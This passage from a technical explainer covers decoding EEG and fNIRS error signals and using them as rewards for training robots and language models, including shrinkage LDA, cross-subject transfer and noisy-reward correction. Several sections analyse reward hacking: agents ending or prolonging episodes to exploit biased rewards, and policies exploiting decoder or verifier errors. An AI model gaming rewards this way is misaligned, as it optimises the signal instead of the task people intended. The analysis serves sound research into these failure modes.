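Here $x$ is the list of 768 features, and each $\mu$ is the average of $x$ over one kind of trial. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much each feature varies between trials and which features vary together. The constant $b$ puts zero halfway between the two averages, so a positive score means the trial looks more like an error.

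Without $\Sigma$, the weights would be the difference between the two average responses. Including it lets the decoder subtract noise that several electrodes share. In a simulation by Blankertz and colleagues, a decoder using two informative electrodes has an error rate of 15%. The rate rises to 37% when a rhythm from the back of the head spreads to both electrodes. Adding a third electrode directly over the source of the rhythm lowers it to 16%, even though that electrode carries no information about the task. A large weight on an electrode therefore doesn't mean that the response comes from there.

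If the features follow a bell curve with the same covariance in both kinds of trial, the function $\sigma$ from the Bradley–Terry model converts the score into the probability of an error. A score of 0.85 becomes $\sigma(0.85)$, or about 0.70. But this figure is correct only if errors are as common as correct statements, as they were in the experiment. If a chatbot makes an error in only one statement out of 20, the same brain response implies a probability of about 0.11. Anyone who uses the decoder's output as a probability has to correct for this, which requires estimating how often the system is wrong.

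### Too many features, too few trials

Each participant read 160 statements. The researchers discarded about nine per person because the participant had misjudged them or was unsure, and fitted the decoder on 80% of the rest, roughly 121 trials. The covariance matrix for 768 features has 295,296 distinct entries.

These numbers make ordinary LDA impossible. Once the two averages are subtracted, 121 trials can vary in at most 119 independent directions. The data appear to have no noise in the remaining 649 directions, and because LDA divides by the noise, it would have to divide by zero. Somewhat more data would make the calculation possible but not reliable, since a direction that happened to show little noise would receive an enormous weight.

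Regularisation limits such weights. The usual method for LDA, called shrinkage, mixes the estimated covariance matrix with a much simpler one:

$$\tilde{\Sigma} = (1-\gamma)\,\hat{\Sigma} + \gamma\,\nu I$$

The matrix $\nu I$ describes noise that is equally strong in every feature and uncorrelated between features, with $\nu$ set to the average noise level. At $\gamma = 0$ the decoder uses its noise estimate unchanged, and at $\gamma = 1$ it ignores the structure of the noise. A formula can calculate a value in between from the data. Blankertz and colleagues used this method to cut the error rate from 25% to 4% on one typewriter user's recording, which had 385 features and 750 trials. The chatbot study had twice as many features and about a sixth as many trials.

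Shrinkage can't make up for a weak signal, though. The decoder for false statements averaged 66% accuracy during calibration and did worse on the 20% of trials held back for testing. That was only about 30 trials per person, and random guessing would get at least 20 of 30 right about once in 20 attempts. For the same reason, *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, an experiment in which people taught a robot through error responses, puts chance at 58% to 60% instead of 50%.

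### What neural networks change

In the pipeline above, a person chose the frequency band and the time slices. A neural network can learn equivalents from the data. EEGNet, which many of these studies use, learns filters that pick out patterns over time, learns how to combine the electrodes for each filter, and then summarises the result. The version that Wyman and Hirshfield trained on three electrodes has 2,017 adjustable numbers, which is tiny by the standards of modern AI, but even a network of that size usually needs recordings from many people.

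It is less clear how much the networks help. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking ERP Analysis*, compared 13 neural networks with hand-designed features on 12 datasets and found that most of the networks did better. But the features were general statistics, such as the average power in a frequency band, fed into a simple linear classifier. Wyman and Hirshfield used a stronger baseline, a classical method that learns its own electrode combinations and then compares covariance matrices. They measured performance as AUROC, the probability that a decoder scores a randomly chosen error trial above a randomly chosen correct one, where 0.5 is chance. EEGNet averaged 0.732 over nine datasets and the classical method averaged 0.716, with each scoring higher on some datasets.

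### Two meanings of "continuous"

Supporters of neural feedback often call it continuous, which can mean that the EEG amplifier records throughout a session or that the decoder gives a graded score instead of a yes or no. A system can have one of these properties without the other. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) trains an EEGNet decoder that outputs any value between 0 and 1, but only for a fixed stretch of EEG after the person sees the result of a robot's action.

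A graded score also doesn't necessarily measure how bad an error is. A decoder trained on "error" and "correct" labels estimates the probability that an error occurred, so an obvious but trivial slip may score 0.9 while a subtle but disastrous one scores 0.6. To measure severity, researchers have to train the decoder on examples graded by severity, which few have done.

### Knowing when the event happened

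Each weight in the worked example applies to a particular delay after a word. If a reader reaches the word 150 milliseconds later than the software assumes, every response arrives three slices late and the software applies the wrong weights. Experimenters avoid this by controlling when each event appears. That doesn't work for a robot that moves smoothly for five seconds or a paragraph on a screen, because neither gives the software a distinct start time for each response.

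One solution is to run the decoder repeatedly on a sliding window. Kim, Maurus and colleagues tested this in *Continuous ErrP detections during multimodal human-robot interaction*, using a simulated robot that announced a tool and then reached for either that tool or another one. The decoder processed the latest 0.9 seconds of EEG every 0.05 seconds. Across nine people, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on error and correct trials) was 91%, with individuals ranging from 80% to 97%.

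That result is limited because Kim and colleagues counted only windows that ended within a preset two-second stretch, when the robot's choice was already clear. The score is therefore little guide to how often the decoder would raise false alarms during the rest of the movement. These could be a serious problem, because a decoder that runs every 0.05 seconds makes 1,200 decisions a minute. A false alarm rate of just 1% would produce 12 false alarms a minute, although overlapping windows would tend to bunch them together.

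In *Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials*, Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and Müller-Putz (2019) went further by letting the decoder intervene. Fifteen people guided a robot arm with their right hand, and in 30% of trials the arm stopped responding without warning. If the decoder then detected an error response, the person regained control. The true positive rate was 70% and the true negative rate was 86.8%. These rates, however, are for a very noticeable error that begins at a precise moment.

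Even these decoders need event times for calibration. *Towards unlocking motor control in spinal cord injured*, for example, calibrated its decoder on 22 error trials aligned to the moment of the error and 50 correct trials, which had no such moment and were each given a made-up one. The decoder later ran without error times as input. Sliding windows therefore remove the need for event times only during use, and only if the same kind of error has occurred at known times before.

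Another option is to choose features that depend less on exact timing. *Error-related potentials during continuous feedback* compared voltages over time with the strength of different frequencies for decoding errors in a game. There was no significant difference between them when event times were known, but the frequencies worked much better when event times were unknown. Even with known times, accuracy was only about 65% when the cursor moved in the wrong direction and about 75% when it hit something. The researchers note that this was lower than in similar work with discrete events.

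For reading, eye tracking could supply the missing times, because the moment when the eyes land on a word can serve as the event. *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* included a phase in which participants used a simulated chatbot while a tracker followed their gaze, but left the analysis of that phase for a later study. It also had to drop four of its 18 participants because their gaze data were too noisy. Even with a good tracker, the brain's responses to successive words would overlap. Readers' eyes usually rest on a word for about a quarter of a second, so the N400 to one word arrives when they are already looking at the next word or the one after. Each eye movement also adds its own voltage to the recording.

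### The Tufts study: decoding how well an agent is doing

Precise timing matters less with fNIRS because the blood response it measures is slow. Santaniello and colleagues at Tufts used fNIRS to look for a more general signal of whether an agent is performing well or badly. Their study is the fullest test so far of fNIRS decoding for neural feedback, and its results are mixed.

The team recruited 25 people aged 19 to 27 and analysed data from 23. Each of the three tasks (robot arm, lunar lander and flying bird) had a passive version, in which participants watched, and an active version, in which they steered, making six conditions. Each person did three or four conditions, for two to five minutes each, and every condition had at least 10 people.

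In the passive versions, the agent started out competent, but the software could switch it into a failing state for the rest of the attempt. A "suboptimal" robot arm moved smoothly to the wrong place, while a "worst-case" arm jerked about and might drop or throw the block. For the lander, suboptimal usually meant landing outside the flags and worst-case meant crashing. Everything after the switch received the corresponding label, so the labels describe the agent's behavior, and participants were not asked to judge it moment by moment.

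The researchers also made a graded label. They trained ten good policies for each task and measured how far the agent's action was from what each of them would have done. For the robot arm, the label at time $t$ was

$$E(t) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} \lVert a_t - \pi_k(s_t) \rVert$$

where $a_t$ is the agent's action and $\pi_k(s_t)$ is the action of the $k$-th good policy in the same situation. Using ten policies avoids punishing an agent for taking a different but equally good route. For the other two tasks, the team compared probabilities of actions instead of distances.

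The team cut the recording into windows of five to seven seconds, starting a new one every one or two seconds. For each window, they computed six statistics, such as the average and the slope, on each of eight signals, which gave 48 features. Each window took the label that applied at its last moment. This is slightly odd because the blood response is delayed. A window that ends one second after the agent starts to fail is labeled "suboptimal", but it shows hardly any of the brain's response to the failure.

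The team scored its classifiers with F1, which combines the share of a classifier's detections that are correct with the share of cases it finds. Models trained and tested on one person did well, with an F1 of 0.79 for two labels and 0.75 for three. The table shows results for a small neural network trained on several people at once. "Same people" means the test data came from people also in the training data. "Fine-tuned" means the model was then trained further on 20% of the new person's data.

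| Condition | Two labels: same people | New people | Fine-tuned | Three labels: same people | New people | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, watching | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Robot, steering | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Lander, watching | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Lander, steering | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
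| Bird, watching | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Bird, steering | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Average | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Chance | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The models did no better than guessing, on average, when tested on new people. Fine-tuning helped, but with two labels it raised the average only to 0.55, which is still close to chance.

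In their abstract, Santaniello and colleagues say that fine-tuning raised F1 by 17% for two labels and 41% for three. The three-label figure fits the table, where the average rises by about 42%. But the two-label average rises from 0.490 to 0.553, or about 13%, and averaging the gains of the six conditions gives about 14%. Rounding in the table is too small to explain the gap. The percentages also make the gains sound larger than they are, since both averages start at or below chance. In absolute terms, F1 rose by 0.06 for two labels and 0.12 for three.

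The same pattern is sharper for the graded labels, where performance is measured by R², the share of the variation in the label that a model accounts for. On people whose data was used in training, R² averaged 0.81 for steering and 0.77 for watching, but these models also failed to generalize to new people. In the lander steering condition, R² was 0.01 for a new person and 0.23 after fine-tuning on 30% of that person's data. This was the only condition in which fine-tuning made the model at all useful.

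Differences between people's brains could explain the whole drop, but the high scores may also be inflated. If windows last six seconds and a new one starts every second, neighbouring windows share five of their six seconds. The team used 60% of the data for training and split the rest between testing and validation, but does not say whether it kept neighbouring windows in the same set. If it assigned them at random, about 84% of test windows would have had an immediate neighbour in the training set, before allowing for the windows that the team removed to balance the labels. A model could then score well by recognising test windows that mostly overlapped with its training data.

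Removing the overlap would not fully solve this. The team's filter let through fluctuations as slow as one cycle in 1,000 seconds, which is longer than any condition lasted. Blood flow that drifts upwards over three minutes would make windows from the same attempt look alike, and these often share a label. Holding back whole attempts, or the last part of the session, for testing would be safer. The tests on new people avoid both problems, so their near-chance results are the more trustworthy numbers in the study.

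Boredom may also have played a part, since someone who has stopped paying attention to an agent probably has little reaction to decode. Participants described watching the lander and the bird as "boring", and the only condition the researchers singled out as promising for new people was watching the robot arm.

This study tested only the decoder in the proposed NEURO-LOOP system and didn't train an agent, so it can't show whether scores like these would be good enough for training.

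### Can one decoder work for everyone?

EEG decoders for error responses transfer between people much better than this. Wyman and Hirshfield tested each person with a decoder trained only on other people's data, using three electrodes and no calibration. With EEGNet, AUROC was 0.87 for people's own slips in a reaction task, and 0.86 and 0.79 in two datasets where people saw feedback that was right or wrong. AUROC varied a lot between people, with a standard deviation of about 0.1, and the last two datasets had only 11 and 6 people.

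The same network scored only 0.59 for the N400, in a task that compared words related and unrelated to what came before. This was the lowest score of the nine datasets, and the task was the closest to reading a chatbot's answers. The task provided only about 120 trials per person, and more electrodes improved all the methods, so 0.59 is not the upper limit. Still, the result adds evidence that success with robot errors may not carry over to text.

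Wyman and Hirshfield also examined their own decoder's false alarms. On average, these looked like weaker versions of real error responses, which the researchers take as a sign that the decoder's mistakes have a physiological explanation. People may have reacted to some of the correct trials. But a decoder that detects a certain shape will also pick out random noise that happens to have that shape, and the average of those trials would look like an error response too.

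Decoders for some kinds of brain activity may not transfer between people at all. *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG* (2026) describes decoders for words that people imagined saying. In its best dataset, the decoders scored 12.7 percentage points above chance on the person they were trained on and exactly at chance on anyone else. Training on people whose own data were easy to decode did not produce better decoders for others. Decoders for error responses probably transfer better because these responses have roughly the same shape in most people. However, *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* reports that the timing of the peaks in these responses differs between studies, even those with similar tasks.

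Researchers can also make calibration easier without a universal decoder. In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, a decoder was trained on brain recordings from people watching a simulated robot make staged mistakes, then used while the same people interacted with the robot. Balanced accuracy was 91%. The experimenters already knew which actions were wrong, so nobody had to press a button to label them. This works for robots whose mistakes can be staged, but it is harder for matters of taste, where only the person knows what counts as a mistake.

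EEG foundation models are a more ambitious approach. They first learn from thousands of hours of unlabelled recordings and are then meant to need only a few examples of a new task. Wang and colleagues tested three of them, including one trained on more than 9,000 hours of EEG, on people whose data the models had not seen. The three models showed no clear advantage over networks trained from scratch, and an ordinary network called EEGConformer performed best overall, possibly because most EEG foundation models are designed for ongoing activity, such as sleep or rest, and not for brief responses to events.

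Results on a wider range of tasks are more favourable. In *OmniEEG-Bench* (2026), nine foundation models beat EEGNet and seven beat EEGConformer when researchers retrained the whole model for each task. When they trained only a simple classifier on top of the unchanged model, just five beat EEGConformer. *AdaBrain-Bench* (2025) likewise finds great potential for transfer to new people, with considerable room for improvement on individual tasks. Such claims are hard to compare because, as *EEG-FM-Bench* (2025) notes, developers have tested their models on different datasets and prepared the data differently. Full retraining also makes foundation models less appealing, since it requires plenty of labelled recordings for the new task. *OmniEEG-Bench* lists responses to naturalistic stimuli among the hardest things to decode, and chatbot answers that people read at their own pace would be closer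 to such stimuli than a staged robot error.

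## Turning the score into a training signal

A decoder might output 0.7 as the probability that a viewer noticed an error, but a learning algorithm needs a rule for using that number. The number can serve as a reward, adjust the algorithm's estimate of how good an action is, change the action probabilities directly, or determine which of two answers counts as better. These rules differ in how many readings people must supply and how much damage a wrong reading does.

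### Adding the score to a reward

The most direct rule makes the neural score the whole reward. If $p_t$ is the decoded probability that the viewer saw an error at step $t$, the reward can be

$$R_t = 0.5 - p_t$$

A confident error detection then gives the agent a reward of almost −0.5, and an uninformative reading of 0.5 gives zero. The formula also has a statistical justification. If a good action should receive a reward of +1 and a bad one −1, and the decoder's probabilities are accurate, the expected reward given the recording is $(1-p_t) - p_t = 1 - 2p_t$, twice the formula's value. Rounding each reading to "error" or "no error" would be simpler but would treat 0.51 and 0.99 alike.

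Some early experiments used the error signal as the only reward. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (Xu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) notes that these experiments involved very few situations and two possible actions. With so few options, an agent repeats each choice often enough for the decoder's misreadings to average out. A robot arm rarely makes exactly the same movement twice, so misreadings would be less likely to average out, and the arm would have no other reward to correct them.

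Most researchers therefore keep a task reward and add the neural score to it, a technique known as reward shaping:

$$r_{\text{total}}(t) = r_{\text{task}}(t) + \alpha\,(0.5 - p_t)$$

*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* uses this formula for a simulated arm with seven joints that moves an object between obstacles. The task reward depends only on successes and collisions, so it gives an untrained arm little guidance, whereas the neural term provides a number at every step. The arm succeeded in 22% of attempts without the neural term, 37% at $\alpha = 0.3$ and 14% at $\alpha = 0.5$. At the highest weight it also had the fewest collisions on average, which the researchers attributed to excessive caution. Results varied enormously between attempts, and the EEG came from people who had watched a different robot, so the experiment is better evidence about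 how to weight a noisy reward than about how people would judge this arm.

Even with a small weight, the neural term can dominate the total reward. At $\alpha = 0.3$ it adds at most 0.15 per step, but over 200 steps that could come to 30. If success is worth 1, an arm could get more reward by moving around without drawing disapproval than by completing the task. The weight therefore has to suit the episode length as well as the decoder's accuracy.

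The weight on the neural reward can also change during training. Xu and colleagues multiplied their neural reward by $3e^{-n/80}$, where $n$ is the number of episodes so far. The weight starts at 3, halves about every 55 episodes and is down to 0.15 after 240. The brain signal guides early exploration, when the agent seldom reaches the goal, and its errors matter less as the task reward takes over. This requires a task reward good enough to take over, and a chatbot learning tact doesn't have one.

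### Changing values and action probabilities

Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate a Q-value for each action, which is the total reward they expect if they take that action now and continue as usual. In their 2026 experiment with recorded fNIRS, Santaniello and colleagues tried applying the decoder's output to the reward, to the target for the Q-value, and to the priority that determines how often the algorithm relearns from a stored step. They used one formula for all three:

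$$n_t = \kappa\,\big(x_t + c_t\,\mu(\hat{y}_t)\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the number the algorithm would otherwise have used, $\hat{y}_t$ is the decoder's label for the robot's behaviour and $c_t$ is its confidence in that label. $\mu(\hat{y}_t)$ is the value the researchers expect for behaviour with that label, and $\kappa$ sets the scale. Suppose the target for a Q-value is 0.40, the decoder's label is "optimal" with confidence 0.7, and optimal actions typically have a value of 0.5. With $\kappa = 1$, the new target is $0.40 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.75$, and a less confident label would raise it less.

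Changing the Q-values helped the robot most, changing the priorities helped modestly, and changing the reward made little or no difference. The researchers suspect that Q-values influence the policy most directly, since a change to the reward alters behaviour only after many updates. Reward shaping can still help, as it did in the experiment with the seven-jointed arm.

Developers can also bypass rewards and values altogether. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, use the term "policy shaping" for methods in which feedback modifies or replaces the policy itself. Griffith and colleagues developed one for explicit feedback in *Policy Shaping* (2013), and a simple version of it would suit a decoder. If $C$ is the decoder's accuracy and $\Delta$ is the number of favourable readings an action has received minus the unfavourable ones, the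 probability that the action is right is

$$q(a) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

The algorithm multiplies each action's current probability by $q(a)$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a robot is equally likely to turn left or right, and a decoder with 66% accuracy detects one error response to a left turn. Then $q$ is 0.34 for left and 0.5 for right, which has no readings yet, so the chance of turning left falls from 50% to about 40%. After three such readings, it is 19%. This method never adds readings up over an episode, so an agent can't earn extra reward by taking longer. But it needs several readings of the same choice, which makes it hard to use with chatbots, because they seldom repeat exactly the same sentence.

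### Predicting the neural score

All of these rules become impractical if someone has to watch every step of training. A learned neural reward model solves this by predicting the score from the output alone. Developers record people's reactions to a limited set of outputs and fit a function $f$ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_i \big(f(x_i, y_i) - s_i\big)^2$$

Here $s_i$ is the neural score for output $y_i$ to prompt $x_i$. The policy then trains on $f$, or on a task reward plus $\alpha f$, and nobody needs to wear sensors during this stage. Donoso's proposal for language models includes a second model of this kind.

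The approach also reduces random noise. A function that keeps squared error low predicts roughly the average score of similar outputs, so the noise in the scores for 25 similar explanations can partly average out, even though nobody reads the same text twice. But the model has to learn from the data which outputs are similar, and its predictions are least reliable for behaviour unlike anything the viewers saw.

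Xu and colleagues built a more elaborate version for simple computer games. They first tried "full access", which reads the viewer's brain after every action and subtracts a penalty whenever it detects an error response. In their alternative, people watch a set of complete games before training begins, and a decoder labels each move as right or wrong. They report that this method needed about 76% fewer readings.

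To allow for wrong labels, they treat the viewer as someone who would usually, but not always, choose the better move. The probability that this imagined player chooses action $a$ in situation $s$ is

$$\pi_h(a \mid s) = \exp\!\left(\frac{Q_h(s,a) - V_h(s)}{\tau}\right)$$

where $V_h$ makes the probabilities add up to one and $\tau$ controls how random the choices are. With values of 2 and 1 for two moves and $\tau = 1$, the player picks the better one 73% of the time. Training adjusts $Q_h$ to make $\pi_h$ high for moves labelled right and low for moves labelled wrong. The objective in the paper adds up probabilities, not their logarithms, so one false label can change the total by no more than 1.

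The last step turns these values back into a reward:

$$r_h(s,a) = Q_B(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} Q_B(s',a')$$

Here $s'$ is the situation after the move and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. Subtracting the discounted best value available after a move from the value of the move itself gives the reward that would explain both. $Q_B$ is $Q_h$ plus a correction that depends only on the situation. This correction helps the values fit the way the game moves from one situation to the next, and the researchers could learn it partly from random moves that nobody had watched. The reward still depends on which games people saw. Xu and colleagues chose these with a search method that explores many situations without straying too far from good play.

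### Making preference pairs from two scores

Language model developers often have no step-by-step task reward, but they do have software for training on preference pairs. Harada and Oseki (2025), in *Cognitive Feedback*, use neural scores to create such pairs. Their decoder is itself a language model that receives each word together with the EEG features recorded while someone read it, and outputs one score for the whole text. They fit it with the Bradley–Terry loss from ordinary reward modelling:

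$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{decoder}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(X^+) - s(X^-)\big)$$

$X^+$ is the recording and text of a passage already known to be preferable, and $X^-$ is the same for the other passage. After this training, the decoder scores two new passages, and the higher-scoring one becomes the preferred member of a pair. People read one passage at a time in this experiment, so they didn't have to compare passages. The decoder's preferences are not purely neural because it receives the text as well as the EEG, and a version given only the text was nearly as accurate.

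The pairs then go into direct preference optimisation (DPO). Its loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Each logarithm measures how much more likely the policy $\pi$ is to produce an answer than the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly these differences affect the loss. At the start of training, the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, the bracket becomes 1.39. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss drops to 0.63.

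Comparing two scores is especially useful for brain signals because subtracting one from the other removes shifts that affect both similarly, such as when a reader's responses are unusually strong that day. Comparison can also give more accurate results from a weak decoder. A decoder that sorts single outputs into good and bad with 66% accuracy would rank a good output above a bad one about 72% of the time, provided its scores for good and bad outputs follow normal distributions with equal variance.

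But many pairs have no clear winner. If one output in 20 is bad, only 9.5% of random pairs contain one good and one bad output, and in nearly all the others both are good. The software will still pick a winner in those pairs, mostly based on noise. Discarding pairs with similar scores helps, but it also discards some real differences and keeps pairs in which the noise was large.

### Which action caused the response?

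A score is useful only if the algorithm applies it to the right behaviour. Reinforcement learning researchers call the task of identifying that behaviour the credit assignment problem. It arises even without human feedback. For example, if a robot receives a reward only after placing a cup, the algorithm has to determine which earlier movements helped. Poole and Lee argue that human feedback makes the problem easier, because people can often react shortly after the relevant action.

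EEG is well suited to this if the actions are far enough apart. In the games by Xu and colleagues, the agent moved every 1.5 seconds and the decoder used 800 milliseconds of EEG, so each recording ended before the next move. A robot that adjusts its course 20 times a second would make 16 adjustments in 800 milliseconds, and the algorithm would need a rule for dividing the score between them.

With fNIRS, the response arrives five to seven seconds late. If an agent moves every 1.5 seconds, it makes three or four further moves in that time, and a simple algorithm would reward or punish the wrong one. One remedy is to spread each score over the actions that could have caused it:

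$$\text{credit}_i = \sum_t w(t - t_i)\, s_t$$

Here $t_i$ is the time of action $i$, and $w$ is the share of a score that goes to an action a given number of seconds earlier. Suppose an agent acts once a second and the score at second 10 is −0.3. With equal shares for delays of five, six and seven seconds, the actions at seconds 3, 4 and 5 each receive −0.1. If only the action at second 4 was bad, the other two are wrongly penalized. This error tends to average out over many episodes, because those two actions will also occur next to good ones, but it won't if the same three actions always occur together.

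Santaniello and colleagues used four-second windows in the 2026 experiment and left correction for the delay to future work. If they ended each window at the action it scores, as in their earlier study, the score would mainly reflect what the robot did beforehand. This matters more when the robot makes one brief mistake than when it performs consistently well or badly for many seconds, because in the second case its earlier behaviour resembles its current behaviour. Brain imaging researchers often handle such delays by assuming a standard shape for the blood response and estimating how large each event's response would have to be for the responses together to explain the whole recording.

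Text raises the same problem. Training software often gives every word of an answer the same credit, so one false date lowers the probability of all 400 words in an answer. A neural score for each word would allow much more precise corrections. But the reader may react to a word that reveals the mistake, not the word that caused it. In a mathematical proof, for example, a minus sign dropped in line 2 might go unnoticed until it leads to an impossible result in line 6. A learning algorithm with good value estimates can assign some of the blame to earlier words, as in the earlier example of the robot and the vase, but it needs many examples to learn how.

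### What random decoding errors do

Even a correctly timed score may be wrong. Suppose the true reward $r$ is +1 for a good output and −1 for a bad one, and the decoder produces a reward $\tilde{r}$ that is also +1 or −1. Let $e_+$ be the chance that it turns a good output into −1 and $e_-$ the chance that it turns a bad output into +1. The average decoded reward for a good output is

$$(1-e_+)(+1) + e_+(-1) = 1 - 2e_+$$

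and for a bad output it is

$$e_-(+1) + (1-e_-)(-1) = 2e_- - 1$$

A single formula covers both cases:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{r} \mid r] = (1 - e_+ - e_-)\,r + (e_- - e_+)$$

Substituting +1 or −1 for $r$ gives the two lines above. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive the equivalent result for rewards of 0 and 1 in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, which studies programs that check a language model's answers.

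As long as $e_+ + e_-$ is below 1, the coefficient of $r$ is positive, so random errors weaken the signal but good outputs still get a higher average reward than bad ones. If both error rates are 34%, the average rewards are +0.32 and −0.32 instead of +1 and −1. If the rates add up to exactly 1, the decoder provides no information, and if they add up to more than 1, bad outputs get the higher average reward.

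The constant $e_- - e_+$ adds the same amount to every output. This is harmless when every episode has the same number of steps, or when a chatbot receives one reward per answer. But when the agent can influence how long an episode lasts, the constant becomes a reward or penalty for continuing.

Suppose a robot can finish a job in ten moves, six good (+1 each) and four bad (−1 each), for a true total of +2. It can also drop the object on the first move, which ends the episode with a total of −1. The decoder wrongly flags 40% of good moves as bad and misses 10% of bad ones, so $e_+ = 0.4$ and $e_- = 0.1$. The average decoded reward is then +0.2 for a good move and −0.8 for a bad one. Finishing the job earns 6 × 0.2 − 4 × 0.8 = −2 on average, while dropping the object earns −0.8. A robot that learns from these rewards will drop the object, even though the decoder ranks good moves above bad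 ones. If the decoder instead misses bad moves at a higher rate than it wrongly flags good ones, each extra step adds a small bonus, which favors prolonging the episode.

The choice of formula can create the same effect without any decoding errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* uses $1 - p_t$ as its neural reward, which is never negative. An uninformative reading of 0.5 therefore adds 0.5 to the total reward for every step the robot keeps going, whereas $0.5 - p_t$ would add nothing. Centring the score this way doesn't remove every incentive to linger, because a robot that hovers harmlessly might still produce low error probabilities and earn a small reward at each step.

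Potential-based reward shaping can prevent this. It gives each situation a value $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward when the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$. The agent gains credit when it enters a promising situation and loses it on leaving, so repeatedly entering and leaving earns nothing. This shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but Xu and colleagues point out that developers usually have to specify $\Phi$ in advance. A raw penalty for each detected error does not have this form, so it may change which policy is best.

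### How much a reading is worth

The same formula hides a great deal of variation between single readings. Information theory measures how much a reading reveals in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If good and bad outputs are equally common and the decoder has accuracy $a$ on both, one reading carries

$$I = 1 + a\log_2 a + (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

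bits. The decoder for false statements in *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* averaged 66% during calibration, which gives about 0.08 bits. The best decoders for robot errors in the previous section reached 91%, which gives 0.56 bits, or more than seven times as much.

| Accuracy on good and bad outputs | Bits per reading | Size of average reward (true size 1) | Readings for a majority vote to be right 95% of the time | Flagged words that are truly wrong, if 1 in 20 is |
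|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.01 | 0.10 | about 270 | 6% |
| 66% | 0.08 | 0.32 | 25 | 9% |
| 75% | 0.19 | 0.50 | 9 | 14% |
| 91% | 0.56 | 0.82 | 3 | 35% |

The majority vote assumes that the readings are independent. Showing one person the same sentence 25 times would not produce independent readings, because a repeated mistake stops being surprising. Readings from 25 different people would be closer to independent, but collecting them would take far more effort than collecting a single click.

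The last column follows from how rare mistakes are. If 50 of 1,000 words are wrong, a decoder that catches 66% of wrong words and correctly passes 66% of right ones will flag 33 of the wrong words, but also 323 of the 950 right ones. Only 33 of the 356 flags, about 9%, are justified. An editor would soon ignore such a list, and the share of justified flags falls further as the chatbot makes fewer mistakes.

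The flags could still help in training, because a wrong word is almost twice as likely as a right one to be flagged. With mistakes this rare, each word's reading provides only about 0.015 bits of information, but the readings from two 400-word answers would add up to almost 12 bits. Choosing the better answer provides at most one bit. This is probably the strongest quantitative argument for neural feedback, but it assumes that every word gives an independent reading at 66% accuracy. In ordinary reading, responses to neighbouring words overlap, so the total could be far smaller.

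### Errors that depend on the output

The derivation above assumes that the decoder is equally likely to misread any good output, and likewise any bad one. Brain responses give little reason to expect this. Suppose a decoder scores 60% of accurate but startling sentences as −1, and 60% of false but familiar ones as +1. The accurate sentences then earn 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2 on average, and the false ones earn +0.2. The false sentences score higher, even though the decoder's error rate across all sentences may be acceptable.

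More data won't fix this. When errors are random, more readings bring the average closer to a weakened version of the truth, but here they only increase the algorithm's confidence in the wrong order. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) likewise notes that distorted rewards can change which policy is best. Automatic judges have the same weakness. Cai and colleagues cite tests in which language models acting as verifiers accepted between 35% and 66.8% of wrong answers that began with a promise to solve the problem step by step. A policy in training will learn to exploit such errors because doing so earns reward.

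### Correcting noisy rewards

When errors are random and their rates are known, developers can solve the equation for $r$ and use a corrected reward:

$$\hat{r} = \frac{\tilde{r} - (e_- - e_+)}{1 - e_+ - e_-}$$

*Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) showed that this surrogate equals the true reward on average and that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, still converges to the best policy with it. In the example of the robot that drops its object, the correction would restore the true totals of +2 and −1.

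The correction can't restore lost information. For a decoder with 66% accuracy in both directions, the constant is zero and the correction turns each reading of ±1 into ±3.125. This makes the average right but increases the noise by the same factor, so it has the same effect as a larger $\alpha$. Wang, Liu and Li's upper bound on the data needed grows with $1/(1-e_+-e_-)^2$, which is about 10 at 66% accuracy and 1.5 at 91%. As the sum of the error rates approaches 1, the corrected rewards become too variable to use.

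This also makes pooling corrected readings from different people risky. A reading becomes ±10 if the person's decoder is 55% accurate, but only about ±1.2 if it is 91% accurate. A plain average would give the least reliable readings the most influence, so developers would have to weight them much less.

The correction may also have no effect in language model training. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, has the model write several answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the spread of the group's rewards. This cancels any constant added to the rewards and any change in their scale. Cai and colleagues point out that correcting a two-valued reward before this step therefore leaves the update unchanged, so they apply their corrections after it.

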